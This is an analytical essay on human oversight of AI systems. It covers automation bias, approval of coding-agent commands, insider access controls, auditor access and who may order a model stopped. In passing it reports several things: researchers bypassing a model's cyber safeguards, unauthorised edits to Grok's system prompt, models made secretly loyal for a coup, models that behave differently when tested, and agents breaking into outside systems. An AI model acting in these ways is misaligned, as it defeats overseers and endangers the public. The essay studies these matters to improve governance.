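Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that an overseer reduces risk effectively if and only if they have:

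- **Causal power:** they can make a real difference to the system or its effects.
- **Epistemic access:** they know enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose an action that would reduce it.
- **Self-control:** they can decide on an action and carry it out, which requires them to be alert.
- **Fitting intentions:** they want to reduce the risk, while taking other people's interests into account.

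A caseworker with an override button still lacks causal power if a manager reverses every override. The caseworker lacks epistemic access if the screen shows an income of 1,700 but not the payments behind it. Time pressure can reduce both. A duty to explain decisions may encourage care, but if only overrides require a written report, agreeing with the system becomes the easier choice.

Sterz and colleagues also treat the first three conditions as the conditions for moral responsibility. On this view, an agency cannot fairly blame a caseworker for missing an error that the screen concealed. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to a drone crash than those who had one. This is evidence of how they saw their role and doesn't show how well they performed it.

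Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into monitoring and intervention. Monitoring succeeds only if the relevant information is available and the overseer notices it and interprets it correctly. Intervention requires someone with the authority and skill to act, and an action they can take in the time available. For example, a caseworker with forty claims to clear by evening may not notice a repayment listed on the third page of a record, even though the information is available.

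### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output instead of looking for and weighing evidence. It is most likely when the system is usually right, because people then have good reason to spend their attention elsewhere. Sterz and colleagues also describe an anchoring effect, in which a judge who sees a high risk score for a defendant pays more attention to facts that fit the score.

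The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes two medical experiments in its 2025 paper *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*. In one, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, and experienced radiologists were susceptible too. In the other, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients in written case descriptions. They chose less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation, so an explanation can make an error more persuasive.

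People can also err by rejecting good advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied both tendencies in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024). They recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. Of these, 460 had no AI advice, 474 were advised by a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 were advised by a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants which AI they had and showed them how it graded each characteristic.

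Participants were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher overall, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned more in the experiment by always following either AI. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that this was algorithm aversion, not automation bias. The Commission's EU Policy Lab put it more strongly in an early summary (2024), writing that overseers "largely ignored AI advice".

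That summary overstates the result, because the AI's advice changed whom participants chose. They favoured women without AI, showed no gender preference with the fair AI, and discriminated against women with the generic AI. The fair AI did not remove bias by nationality. Participants' own preferences still affected their choices in every group, so the human check neither blocked the generic AI's bias nor reliably preserved the fair AI's impartiality.

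However, participants in the experiment earned money for choosing applicants who performed well, not for preventing discrimination. Sterz and colleagues call this kind of tension a role conflict. In follow-up interviews, 13 participants said their role was to represent their employer's perspective, and participants also wanted clearer guidance on when to override. A reviewer trained and explicitly required to prevent discrimination might do better. But many organisations assign oversight to the person who already makes the decisions, and the experiment is probably a fair test of that arrangement.

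### Approving the actions of AI agents

Coding agents, which write and run software, often ask permission before they execute a command, so users have to keep reviewing requests while trying to do something else. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of these requests. They could approve that many without being careless, since most commands are harmless. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, so they do not approve everything by reflex, though they may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety.

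Anthropic also commissioned a more direct test, in which a research vendor gave 1,053 paid professional testers a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. It allowed six that they had refused.

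Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most permission requests with that classifier. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also gives no matching figure for harmless commands that the classifier would have blocked, so the comparison covers only how well dangerous commands are stopped, not how well harmless ones are let through. The decline over a session may partly reflect hasty testers getting through more requests. Even so, a refusal rate of 13.6% for a clearly dangerous command is very low, and only a large correction would make it reassuring.

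*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents causing problems with users' files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval request was uninformative; some reports involved both. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cautions that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a need to get on with the work rather than growing trust in the agent.

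Users step in more often once they can see the result. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, users interrupted the agent on 3.5% to 5.2% of prompts but asked for corrections after about 46%. Even so, where the agent wrote all the code, an automated scanner found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 in code that people wrote alone. The two kinds of project may differ in other ways, but users can object often to an agent's work and still miss flaws that don't show up in use.

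Some users seem to supervise agents differently as they gain experience. According to The Decoder's report on Anthropic's February 2026 study, new users let the company's agent proceed without approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users grant it more autonomy. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports that experienced users also interrupt more often. Watching for trouble may be a better use of attention than approving each command, if the user notices a problem before the agent does something irreversible.

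In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) recommend placing checkpoints before actions that are consequential and hard to reverse, instead of asking for approval constantly. Of the 63 public papers and documents about agents they examined, only six made clear where such checkpoints were, while 40 clearly described how the agent's access to tools worked. Developers may have unpublished controls, but an outsider choosing an agent would struggle to find out when a person can still stop it.

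### Why review can add errors

Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as a signal-detection task, in which the overseer has to pick out a few wrong outputs from many right ones. How well this works depends on the share of wrong outputs the overseer catches, the share of right ones they override, and how common errors are.

Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions, of which 100 are wrong. A reviewer catches half of the wrong ones and overrides 2% of the correct ones.

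| | Wrong decisions | Correct decisions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer changes | 50 | 198 | 248 |
| Reviewer leaves alone | 50 | 9,702 | 9,752 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 50 of the 248 changes, about 20%, are right. The reviewer misses 50 errors and creates 198 new ones, so the number of wrong decisions rises from 100 to 248. (This total matches the number of changes only because the reviewer catches exactly half the errors.) Even if the reviewer caught all 100 errors, the 198 new ones would leave more wrong decisions than before the review. A reviewer who catches half the errors would reduce the total only by wrongly overriding less than about 0.5% of correct decisions.

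The same reviewer would improve a worse system. If 500 of the 10,000 decisions were wrong, the reviewer would correct 250 and spoil 190, and the number of errors would fall from 500 to 440. The reviewer breaks even when the system's error rate is about 3.8%. As a system improves, its reviewers therefore have to be more careful about overriding it, even though its reliability gives them less reason to pay attention.

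This arithmetic counts every error equally, which an agency may not want to do. A family wrongly refused housing benefit may lose its home, while a wrong approval costs the agency money. In the first example, review is worthwhile if correcting a wrong decision matters at least four times as much as spoiling a correct one. The calculation also assumes that someone can tell which decisions are wrong. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that people may disagree about what a fair hiring outcome would have been, which makes it hard to tell whether an overseer relied too much on the system.

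Selecting cases better can improve the result without making the reviewer more accurate. If software flags 500 claims that include 80 of the 100 errors, the same reviewer corrects 40 and wrongly changes about eight correct decisions, leaving roughly 68 wrong decisions. At 20 minutes a claim, this takes about 167 hours instead of more than 3,300. But nobody reviews the 20 errors the software missed. Appeals select cases in a similar way, but they miss everyone who does not appeal.

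### Twelve false assumptions

EDPS lists twelve assumptions that organisations and lawmakers often make about oversight, and gives a case where each one did not hold. Not all of the cases involve AI.

| Assumption | Case |
|---|---|
| The system will run only in the conditions its designers expected | In 2016, a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky, and the crash was fatal |
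| The system will hand unusual cases to a person | Babylon Health's symptom checker failed to detect serious conditions such as heart attacks |
| Automation does not influence human judgement | Radiologists became less accurate when an AI system gave them wrong suggestions |
| A decision is not automated if a person supervises it | Police officers in Durham, England, frequently followed a program's predictions of reoffending |
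| Overseers have the authority to decide | An advisory group could not alter how the UK exams regulator applied its grading algorithm in 2020 |
| People and machines work better together | Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX struggled to override an automatic control, which contributed to two fatal crashes |
| Overseers have a workable way to override | Polish job advisers could formally change a program's classifications but often could not do so in practice |
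| Explanations improve oversight | Simple explanations of wrong advice led clinicians to choose worse treatments |
| Oversight makes up for a system's flaws | Many doctors lacked the time or knowledge to challenge unsafe advice from IBM's Watson for Oncology |
| Overseers know what to do | Basque judges and police often lacked the training to interpret a domestic-violence risk score |
| Overseers are able to do the task | A safety driver was watching television on her phone when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018 |
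| Overseers have fitting intentions | Staff on Australia's Robodebt scheme issued debt notices without proper review |

The fourth assumption also matters in law, because some rights depend on whether a person was really involved in the decision.

The Polish and Australian cases are the closest to the housing agency's, and in both, staff faced problems that a better screen would have done little to fix. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment service used a program to sort jobseekers into three groups, which determined how much help they received. Advisers had the authority to change the result, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidelines for doing so, and some local managers discouraged or forbade it. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, a program compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records. Staff were formally responsible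 for checking the resulting debts, but their performance targets rewarded the number of debt notices over their accuracy.

The EDPS selected these cases because oversight failed in them, so they do not show how often it works. They are useful because they show how many things an organisation has to get right, and that the overseer controls few of them.

### Ben Green's critique and the case for better review

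Ben Green, a critic of oversight rules, analysed 41 policy documents from around the world and found repeated calls for human discretion and for limits on fully automated decisions. His critique, as Sterz and colleagues summarise it, is that there is too little evidence that people can reliably do the job these policies give them. Requiring human oversight may then legitimise a flawed system. For example, an agency can answer criticism of its program by pointing to a caseworker who checks the results, even if the caseworker rarely catches errors, and so feel less pressure to fix or abandon it. Green proposes requiring evidence that people can oversee a system before relying on them to do so.

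A common reply is that review fails because organisations set it up badly. Sterz and colleagues cite experiments in which operators found automated errors, and others in which practice with a system's mistakes made people better at spotting them later. Asking reviewers to form their own view before seeing the system's answer may reduce anchoring. Some researchers have had the system offer a short list of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the list has only one answer, that answer is used. Otherwise, a person picks from the list. On some tasks, this made the joint decisions of person and system more accurate.

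*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) recommends interfaces that make the overseer's work more motivating and help people master it. The EDPS also recommends enough time for each case, stable working conditions and freedom to override without fear of punishment. These proposals are sensible, but they don't show how many more errors a reviewer would catch. Sterz and colleagues acknowledge that research on human oversight has produced mixed results, and Green objects that training and similar measures have produced inconsistent gains.

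The evidence for better review comes mostly from experiments on particular tasks. Green's position has more support from systems in actual use, such as Robodebt and the Polish program, where institutions named a human safeguard but made it nearly impossible to exercise. The Joint Research Centre's experiment also supports him, with the qualification about participants' pay. Both positions can be true, because review can work under good conditions even if a rule requiring it does little to create them. But Green is right that the agency should have to show that its reviewers reduce errors, since it chooses their workload, screen and targets.

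The housing agency could test its caseworkers before relying on them. It could add invented claims to their normal queue, some with planted errors, much as Anthropic's vendor planted dangerous commands. It would remove the invented claims before the system issued any decision. The agency would need to count both the errors caseworkers caught and the correct claims they wrongly changed. If the results resembled those in the worked example, having caseworkers review every claim would introduce more errors than it corrected, and the agency would do better to send them fewer claims or repair the model.

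## Who holds privileged access, and who checks how they use it?

The housing agency runs its caseworkers' queue, so it can test them by adding invented claims. It has no comparable way to test the developer's engineers, who could alter the model for every claimant in the city. The developer is primarily responsible for checking those engineers, and most of the methods for doing so are older than AI.

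### Controls inside the developer

Least privilege means giving each person and program only the access a task requires, and only for as long as the task takes. An engineer who maintains a chatbot's website doesn't need to read the model's weights. A researcher who studies activations needs to read the weights but not to overwrite the public version. The principle also applies to AI agents. Surapani and colleagues argue that every consequential action by an agent should be traceable to a person, stay within what that person delegated, and remain open to challenge afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably meet all three requirements.

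For sensitive steps, such as copying the weights or rewriting a system prompt, a company can require approval by two people. Suppose one employee in 100 would misuse a certain power. If two employees are chosen at random and decide independently, both would be willing to misuse it in about one case in 10,000. The weakness is that they may not decide independently. A colleague who approves fifty requests a day may stop reading them, and few employees will refuse a request from the chief executive.

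Separation of duties splits a job so that no one person controls all of it. The person who writes a change does not approve it, and the person who runs the system does not administer its logs. Otherwise, an engineer could make a change and then delete the record of it.

Tamper-evident logs make such deletions noticeable. The software gives each entry a fingerprint, which it calculates from the entry and the previous fingerprint:

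*f*ₙ = *H*(entryₙ, *f*ₙ₋₁)

*H* is a function whose result, the fingerprint, changes if anything in its input changes. If someone alters entry 40 in a log of 100, its fingerprint changes and so do the 60 that follow, because each fingerprint depends on the one before it. An insider could recalculate all of them, so somebody outside the insider's reach has to keep a copy of a recent fingerprint for comparison. The method cannot detect an action that the software never recorded.

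Weights need extra protection because a developer cannot switch off a stolen copy. Because the files are large, one defence is to limit how fast data can leave the secure network. At one megabyte per second, copying a terabyte of weights takes more than 11 days, which gives the company time to notice.

Leading developers say they use several of these controls. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that more than one person had to approve access to the storage holding its research weights. In May 2025, Anthropic announced more than 100 security controls, including two-person authorisation for access to weights and limits on outgoing data. Anthropic did not claim in its policy at the time to stop sophisticated insiders, meaning people who already had, or could obtain, lasting access to the systems that process the weights. Customers and affected people cannot verify the companies' accounts.

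Internal controls are also weaker against the people at the top, who can change the rules or replace whoever enforces them. The board is the remaining check on them. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that follows OpenAI's corporate structure, reports that the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions before they let the company restructure. One requires directors deciding on safety and security to consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that advanced AI benefits all of humanity. This duty is strong as written, but directors can act only on problems that somebody brings to them.

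### The changes to Grok's system prompt

A well-known misuse of privileged access to a chatbot came to light in February 2025, when users of Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, found an instruction in its system prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI's head of engineering blamed an employee who had made the change without asking, and the company removed the instruction.

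On 14 May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when users of the social network X asked it about unrelated subjects. xAI said that someone had modified the bot's prompt without authorisation early that morning to make it give a particular answer on a political topic. The person, whom xAI did not name, had bypassed the company's existing review process for prompt changes.

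xAI said it would prevent employees from changing the prompt without review, have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock, and publish its system prompts for anyone to read and criticise. Mandatory review is the most important of these remedies, since a review that staff can skip protects only against honest mistakes. Publishing the prompts is also useful, but outsiders have to trust that the system runs the published text.

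None of this prevented a worse episode in July 2025, when Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. xAI attributed it to an update to the software around the model that restored old instructions and was live for 16 hours. The company did not describe the update as unauthorised, and requiring two people to approve a change is little help if both approve a bad one.

Users noticed the May change within hours because the answers were obviously off topic. They would probably have taken much longer to notice a prompt that slightly favoured one politician, and an edit to the weights would not appear in any published prompt.

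### Could exclusive access help a few people seize power?

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), consider a much larger misuse of access. They observe that anyone who wants to seize or keep power has needed many other people, including soldiers, officials and engineers, and that these people's ability to refuse is one of the main protections against a coup. If AI systems could do these people's work, whoever controlled the systems would need far fewer willing helpers.

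They describe several ways this could happen. A leader could openly replace staff, who owe duties to an institution, with AI systems that obey the leader personally. Someone with access to training could make a model secretly loyal to one person or group while it appeared to serve everyone. The model might then pass that loyalty on to models it helped to build. A small group could also keep the most capable systems to itself and use them for hacking, weapons development and political strategy, while its opponents relied on weaker ones.

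Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers audit models for secret loyalties, prohibit models from assisting a coup, and share the most powerful capabilities among several independent parties. An audit would make a secret loyalty more likely to be discovered but could still miss it, since the auditing exercises with planted objectives had mixed results.

The argument depends heavily on one group having much better AI than everyone else. If several developers have similarly capable AI, a rival's systems could help to detect or resist an attack, which is a good reason to doubt that a lasting monopoly is likely. However, public releases are an imperfect guide to who is ahead, because a developer can use a model internally before releasing it. The rules for that period are less extensive. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, covers externally deployed models, but it covers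 internal ones only in some cases, for risks that come from evading oversight.

A group with excellent software would still have to control territory and people. Davidson and colleagues answer that armed forces are automating, so the danger grows as AI operates more weapons and vehicles. If they are right, the scenario requires much more than access to a model, and governments can reduce the risk by deciding how far to automate their forces and who commands the systems.

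Giving everyone access would replace one danger with another, because a system that could help a small group overthrow a government could probably also help others build weapons. Sharing access among a few bodies with opposed interests, such as a legislature, a court-appointed auditor and a rival agency, seems a better compromise. Nobody can calculate the chance of such a coup from past cases, since none involved AI with these abilities. But the basic precautions would also have made the May change to Grok harder, so developers have reason to adopt them even if they think a coup is unlikely.

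Another objection to unchecked access applies even if nobody abuses it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea of non-domination, which requires that nobody have an uncontrolled capacity to interfere arbitrarily in other people's lives. Rost's test is whether affected people can in practice challenge, review and override the decisions made about them. A developer with good intentions would fail this test if the people subject to its system could do nothing when those intentions changed.

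### What deployers, auditors and governments can see and do

Outsiders get access by contract, by invitation or by law, and the source of their access largely determines what they can do with it.

| Outsider | Source of access | What it can usually see | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Contract with the developer | Its own inputs, outputs and tool calls | Block actions in its own software, or stop using the model |
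| Auditor or evaluator | The developer's invitation | Whatever the developer agrees to show, sometimes including unreleased models | Report its findings, often after the developer has checked them for secrets |
| Government testing institute in the US or UK | Voluntary agreement | Some models before release, and some of their safeguards | Report flaws to the developer and advise the government |
| European Commission | The EU's AI Act | Documents, and the model itself if it needs to evaluate it | Demand access and fine a developer that refuses |

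Lim's main lesson from the simulated payment disputes is that a deployer's ability to see a problem is separate from its ability to stop one. In some arrangements, the deployer had a gateway, like the checkpoint that Surapani and colleagues recommend between a model and its tools. Serious failures occurred in 3.13% of cases with a gateway, compared with 5.53% without one. Attempts to intervene succeeded 39.52% of the time with a gateway, compared with 0.47% without one.

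Logs were more useful after a failure. With no record of inputs and outputs, the deployer could not diagnose any failures. It could diagnose 37.41% with partial records and 78.57% with complete ones. Restricting the agent's tools cut serious failures from 4.48% to 0.60%, but the share of tasks it completed also fell, from 84.51% to 60.06%.

The study used 1.35 million invented cases and scripted agents instead of real language models, so these percentages do not describe any actual payment system. Some were almost inevitable, such as the very low blocking rates for monitors that had no means of blocking an action. Lim also tested only some of the possible access arrangements, so an average for those "with a gateway" may partly reflect their other advantages. The distinction is still sound, because a gateway would let the housing agency hold a suspicious award before paying it, whereas with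 good logs alone the agency would find out about the award the next morning.

Government institutes have access to models that deployers cannot see. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the company's voluntary agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute. In 2025, CAISI found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take control of a user's session, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. By May 2026, according to Perez, CAISI's agreements also covered Microsoft, Google and xAI.

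Voluntary agreements can influence what companies do. Perez recounts that OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 in June 2026 at the US government's request, though it protested and no law required the delay. But a company can leave such an agreement, and an executive order signed that month expressly declined to authorise any requirement that the government clear new models in advance. Perez therefore proposes enforceable access for regulators and independent evaluators.

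### Deeper audits and the developers' objections

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. They describe the limits of testing from outside and point out that gradients help an auditor find harmful inputs efficiently, that retraining can bring out abilities a model normally doesn't show, and that documents about how the developer built the model help the auditor decide where to look. The later experiments with planted behaviours support only part of this argument, since the best tools in those tests worked through ordinary prompts. Documents and staff interviews may well be more valuable than activations for many questions, and an auditor cannot get them through an API.

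Developers reply that each additional person with deep access adds a risk of leaks. Casper and colleagues suggest having auditors work on the developer's premises, binding them by contract, and giving them de facto white-box access, which does not let them copy the weights. Developers now use similar arrangements, so security is a weak reason to refuse access, though it is a reason to design it carefully.

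Trade secrets are harder to deal with. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Anthropic and OpenAI worried in autumn 2026 that evaluators working inside one company could take what they learned to a rival. Measures under discussion included having employees watch evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the information a company most wants to protect can be what an outsider needs to judge a model's risk. For instance, a developer's training methods are commercially valuable and may also explain why a model deceives its users.

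An evaluator may also want to keep its test questions secret, because a developer that knows them can train a model to pass. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which Google could not see the evaluator's prompts. Google's researchers expect this secrecy to matter most for cybersecurity tests and evaluations by government bodies.

Access may not be enough even when both sides agree on it. Rost contrasts today's leading models with COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending and is opaque because its owner keeps it secret, which forced disclosure could fix. Recent language models can sometimes recognise a test and behave differently during it, and Rost argues that full access to the weights and training logs does not resolve this problem. Disclosure would still have exposed the instruction in Grok's prompt, and it would settle many disputes about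 ordinary deployments, including the housing agency's.

### Access that the law requires

The European Commission has the strongest formal powers over general-purpose models, which include the large language models that other companies build on. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce two provisions of the AI Act:

- Article 91 lets it demand documents and other information from the developer.
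- Article 92 lets it evaluate a model if that information is insufficient to judge whether the developer is complying, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, meaning a large-scale danger from the most capable models. It can appoint independent experts and ask for access through an API or other technical means, including source code.

A developer that refuses can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 92 does not mention weights or activations, so the Commission might have to argue that they fall under "technical means". The Commission also needs people who can make sense of what it receives because, as Lim notes, the legal right to obtain logs is different from the ability to interpret them.

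American law requires less for now. MINT Research reports that Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. From 1 January 2028, the law will require developers that build the most advanced models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries. Developers will still choose and pay their auditors, as companies do with financial audits.

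Courts can also provide a check, but more slowly. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and that the state's attorney general alleged that 80 incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face, showed a loss of control. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal records, but it usually begins after the harm.

Medical devices show how much further regulation of AI can go. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,250 devices that use AI by early 2025, according to Rost. The FDA reviews evidence before a device goes on sale, keeps a public database of problems reported afterwards, and can withdraw its authorisation. Rost rates accountability under this system as strong, though that rating is one person's judgement. Most of these devices do one narrow task that reviewers can test, so the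 same procedure would not work as well for a general-purpose model. But the system does show that a regulator can have routine access to evidence without waiting for a scandal or relying on a voluntary pledge.

### The White House accord and the embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring independent evaluators into the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised evaluators "employee-like access". An outside tester normally receives a finished or nearly finished model and reports how the model behaves. An embedded evaluator works inside the company and can also study how the company trained the model, what its own tests found and how its staff use it.

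The White House accord of 29 September was broader but vaguer. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported that executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed it. They pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to have an independent auditor or evaluator assess their safety practices. The accord is voluntary, and CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that it was still unclear who would pay the evaluators, how much they would see and to whom they would report.

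The right to publish was an early point of dispute. Reuters reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over evaluators' publications as late as 5 October, although Amodei had promised the evaluators freedom from editorial control. Anthropic replied that this account did not describe all its discussions and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions. It reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

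OpenAI also dismissed three employees in October for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them told CNBC they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever is right, the dismissals may make staff more cautious about talking to evaluators, who depend on staff to tell them where to look.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

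| Assessor | What it examines | Notable limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors | It needs OpenAI's confirmation, or independent evidence, to publish what employees tell it |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
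| Goodfire | The internals of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

These are serious projects, but they do not provide the access Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce will see a handful of models, their raw chains of thought and selected internal tests, and OpenAI decides on any request for more. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to its staff. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors may ask to speak to employees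 it has not already approved.

The blogger thezvi adds in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This is probably the most important gap. An assessor can find that a test for deception is well designed without learning whether managers delayed a release when a model failed it. The compliance audits in Illinois may come closer to checking this, but not before 2028.

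Some of the terms do protect the assessors' independence. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, although OpenAI covers its computing costs, and it will publish which of its requests for access OpenAI refused. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's full, unredacted report. Under the terms that Apollo Research published, OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also stresses the organisation's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Readers who know those limits can avoid treating a favourable report as a complete one.

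Anthropic's plan sounds more generous, with access comparable to an employee's, but the company had settled less of it by October. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is the consultancy Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Anthropic will pay for the work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. By that standard, Accenture is a poor choice, even if Faculty is competent.

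By December 2026, the investigation of the Hugging Face attack by researchers from METR and Redwood Research was still the clearest example of completed work inside one of these companies. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had six days on site. The agents they were studying had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, so the researchers relied heavily on other AI agents to read the material, and acknowledged that those agents had much worse judgement than human researchers. METR was also investigating the incidents in which Anthropic's models broke into outside organisations' systems.

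The new assessments had barely begun. Transluce planned to start in early December and stay for six weeks, until January 2027. Apollo Research's team of six has four months, so it cannot finish before mid-March even if it started on the day of the announcement. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow their pilot with a longer assessment in early 2027, which would also examine how test results affect OpenAI's decisions to release a model.

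## Who may order a system stopped or changed, and who can challenge that?

An evaluator working inside an AI company can warn that a model is dangerous but cannot make the company stop using it. That takes stop authority, the legal or organisational power to order a halt, and whoever holds it may have no technical means of carrying the halt out. Perez proposes four questions for judging any arrangement for stopping a risky machine:

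1. What is it technically possible to stop, how quickly, and with what side effects?
2. Who may order the stop, and over whose objection?
3. What evidence is enough to justify it?
4. Whose knowledge counts in starting, confirming or contesting it?

Anyone who sees somebody in trouble on an escalator may press the red button to stop it. But when a man fell at the bottom of an escalator near Boston in February 2026 and his shirt tightened around his throat, riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the button. He died ten days later. Permission to stop a machine doesn't ensure that anyone will. With AI, people often disagree even about who has permission, as Anthropic and the US government did in June 2026.

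### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic had released one model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers under a programme run with the government. Claude Fable 5, available to the public from 9 June 2026, had classifiers that diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. According to an Anthropic statement quoted in Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the government then learned that Amazon researchers had found a way round these safeguards. The method could make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and show how to exploit them.

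Perez recounts that on 12 June the Commerce Department used export-control rules to make Anthropic cut off all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff, from both models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models from everyone, including American users, whom the directive did not cover.

Anthropic complied but objected. It argued that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The government cited the bypass but disclosed no specific national-security finding. It also never published the directive or stated its legal basis, so it is hard for outsiders to judge which side was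 right about the danger.

Restoring access took a little under three weeks. Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked the demonstrated bypass, and the government validated the fix. Officials had begun to loosen the restrictions on Mythos 5 by 26 June. Access returned on 30 June, and Anthropic redeployed Fable 5 worldwide the next day.

The two sides agreed on the answer to only the first of Perez's four questions, since Anthropic could plainly cut off access. They disagreed about who should have the authority, what evidence was enough, and above all who should have the final say on whether the model was safe. Perez is more positive about how the episode ended, with a defect fixed and checked before access returned in stages. He points out that no statute required any of those steps. Customers who had built their work around Fable 5 had no part in the argument.

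### What forty instruments provide

Perez reviewed forty laws, treaties, standards and company policies on AI from the United States, Europe, China, Korea, Vietnam and international bodies. Only seven contain a binding stopping requirement, which he defines as a public power to order a halt, a private duty to carry one out, or a duty to build systems so that they can be halted.

| Instrument | Who acts | Trigger | What stops |
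|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Overseer, deployer, provider, national authorities, European Commission | Mostly a risk that the company itself identifies, or a breach | A system in use, or its availability on the market |
| Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | Any central government agency, by request | Imminent harm to life or body | A system in use |
| Korea's Framework Act on AI | The science minister | A breach of safety duties | The violation, which may mean the service |
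| Vietnam's Law on AI | Developers and providers; state agencies | A serious incident | A system in use, or its availability |
| China's generative AI measures (2023) | Providers; regulators | Illegal content, or refusal to correct it | The content, then the service |
| China's human-like AI measures (2026) | Providers; regulators | A major security threat, or refusal to correct faults | The service |
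| California's AI Transparency Act | The provider that licenses out a system | A licensee has removed the system's ability to label its output | That licensee's use |

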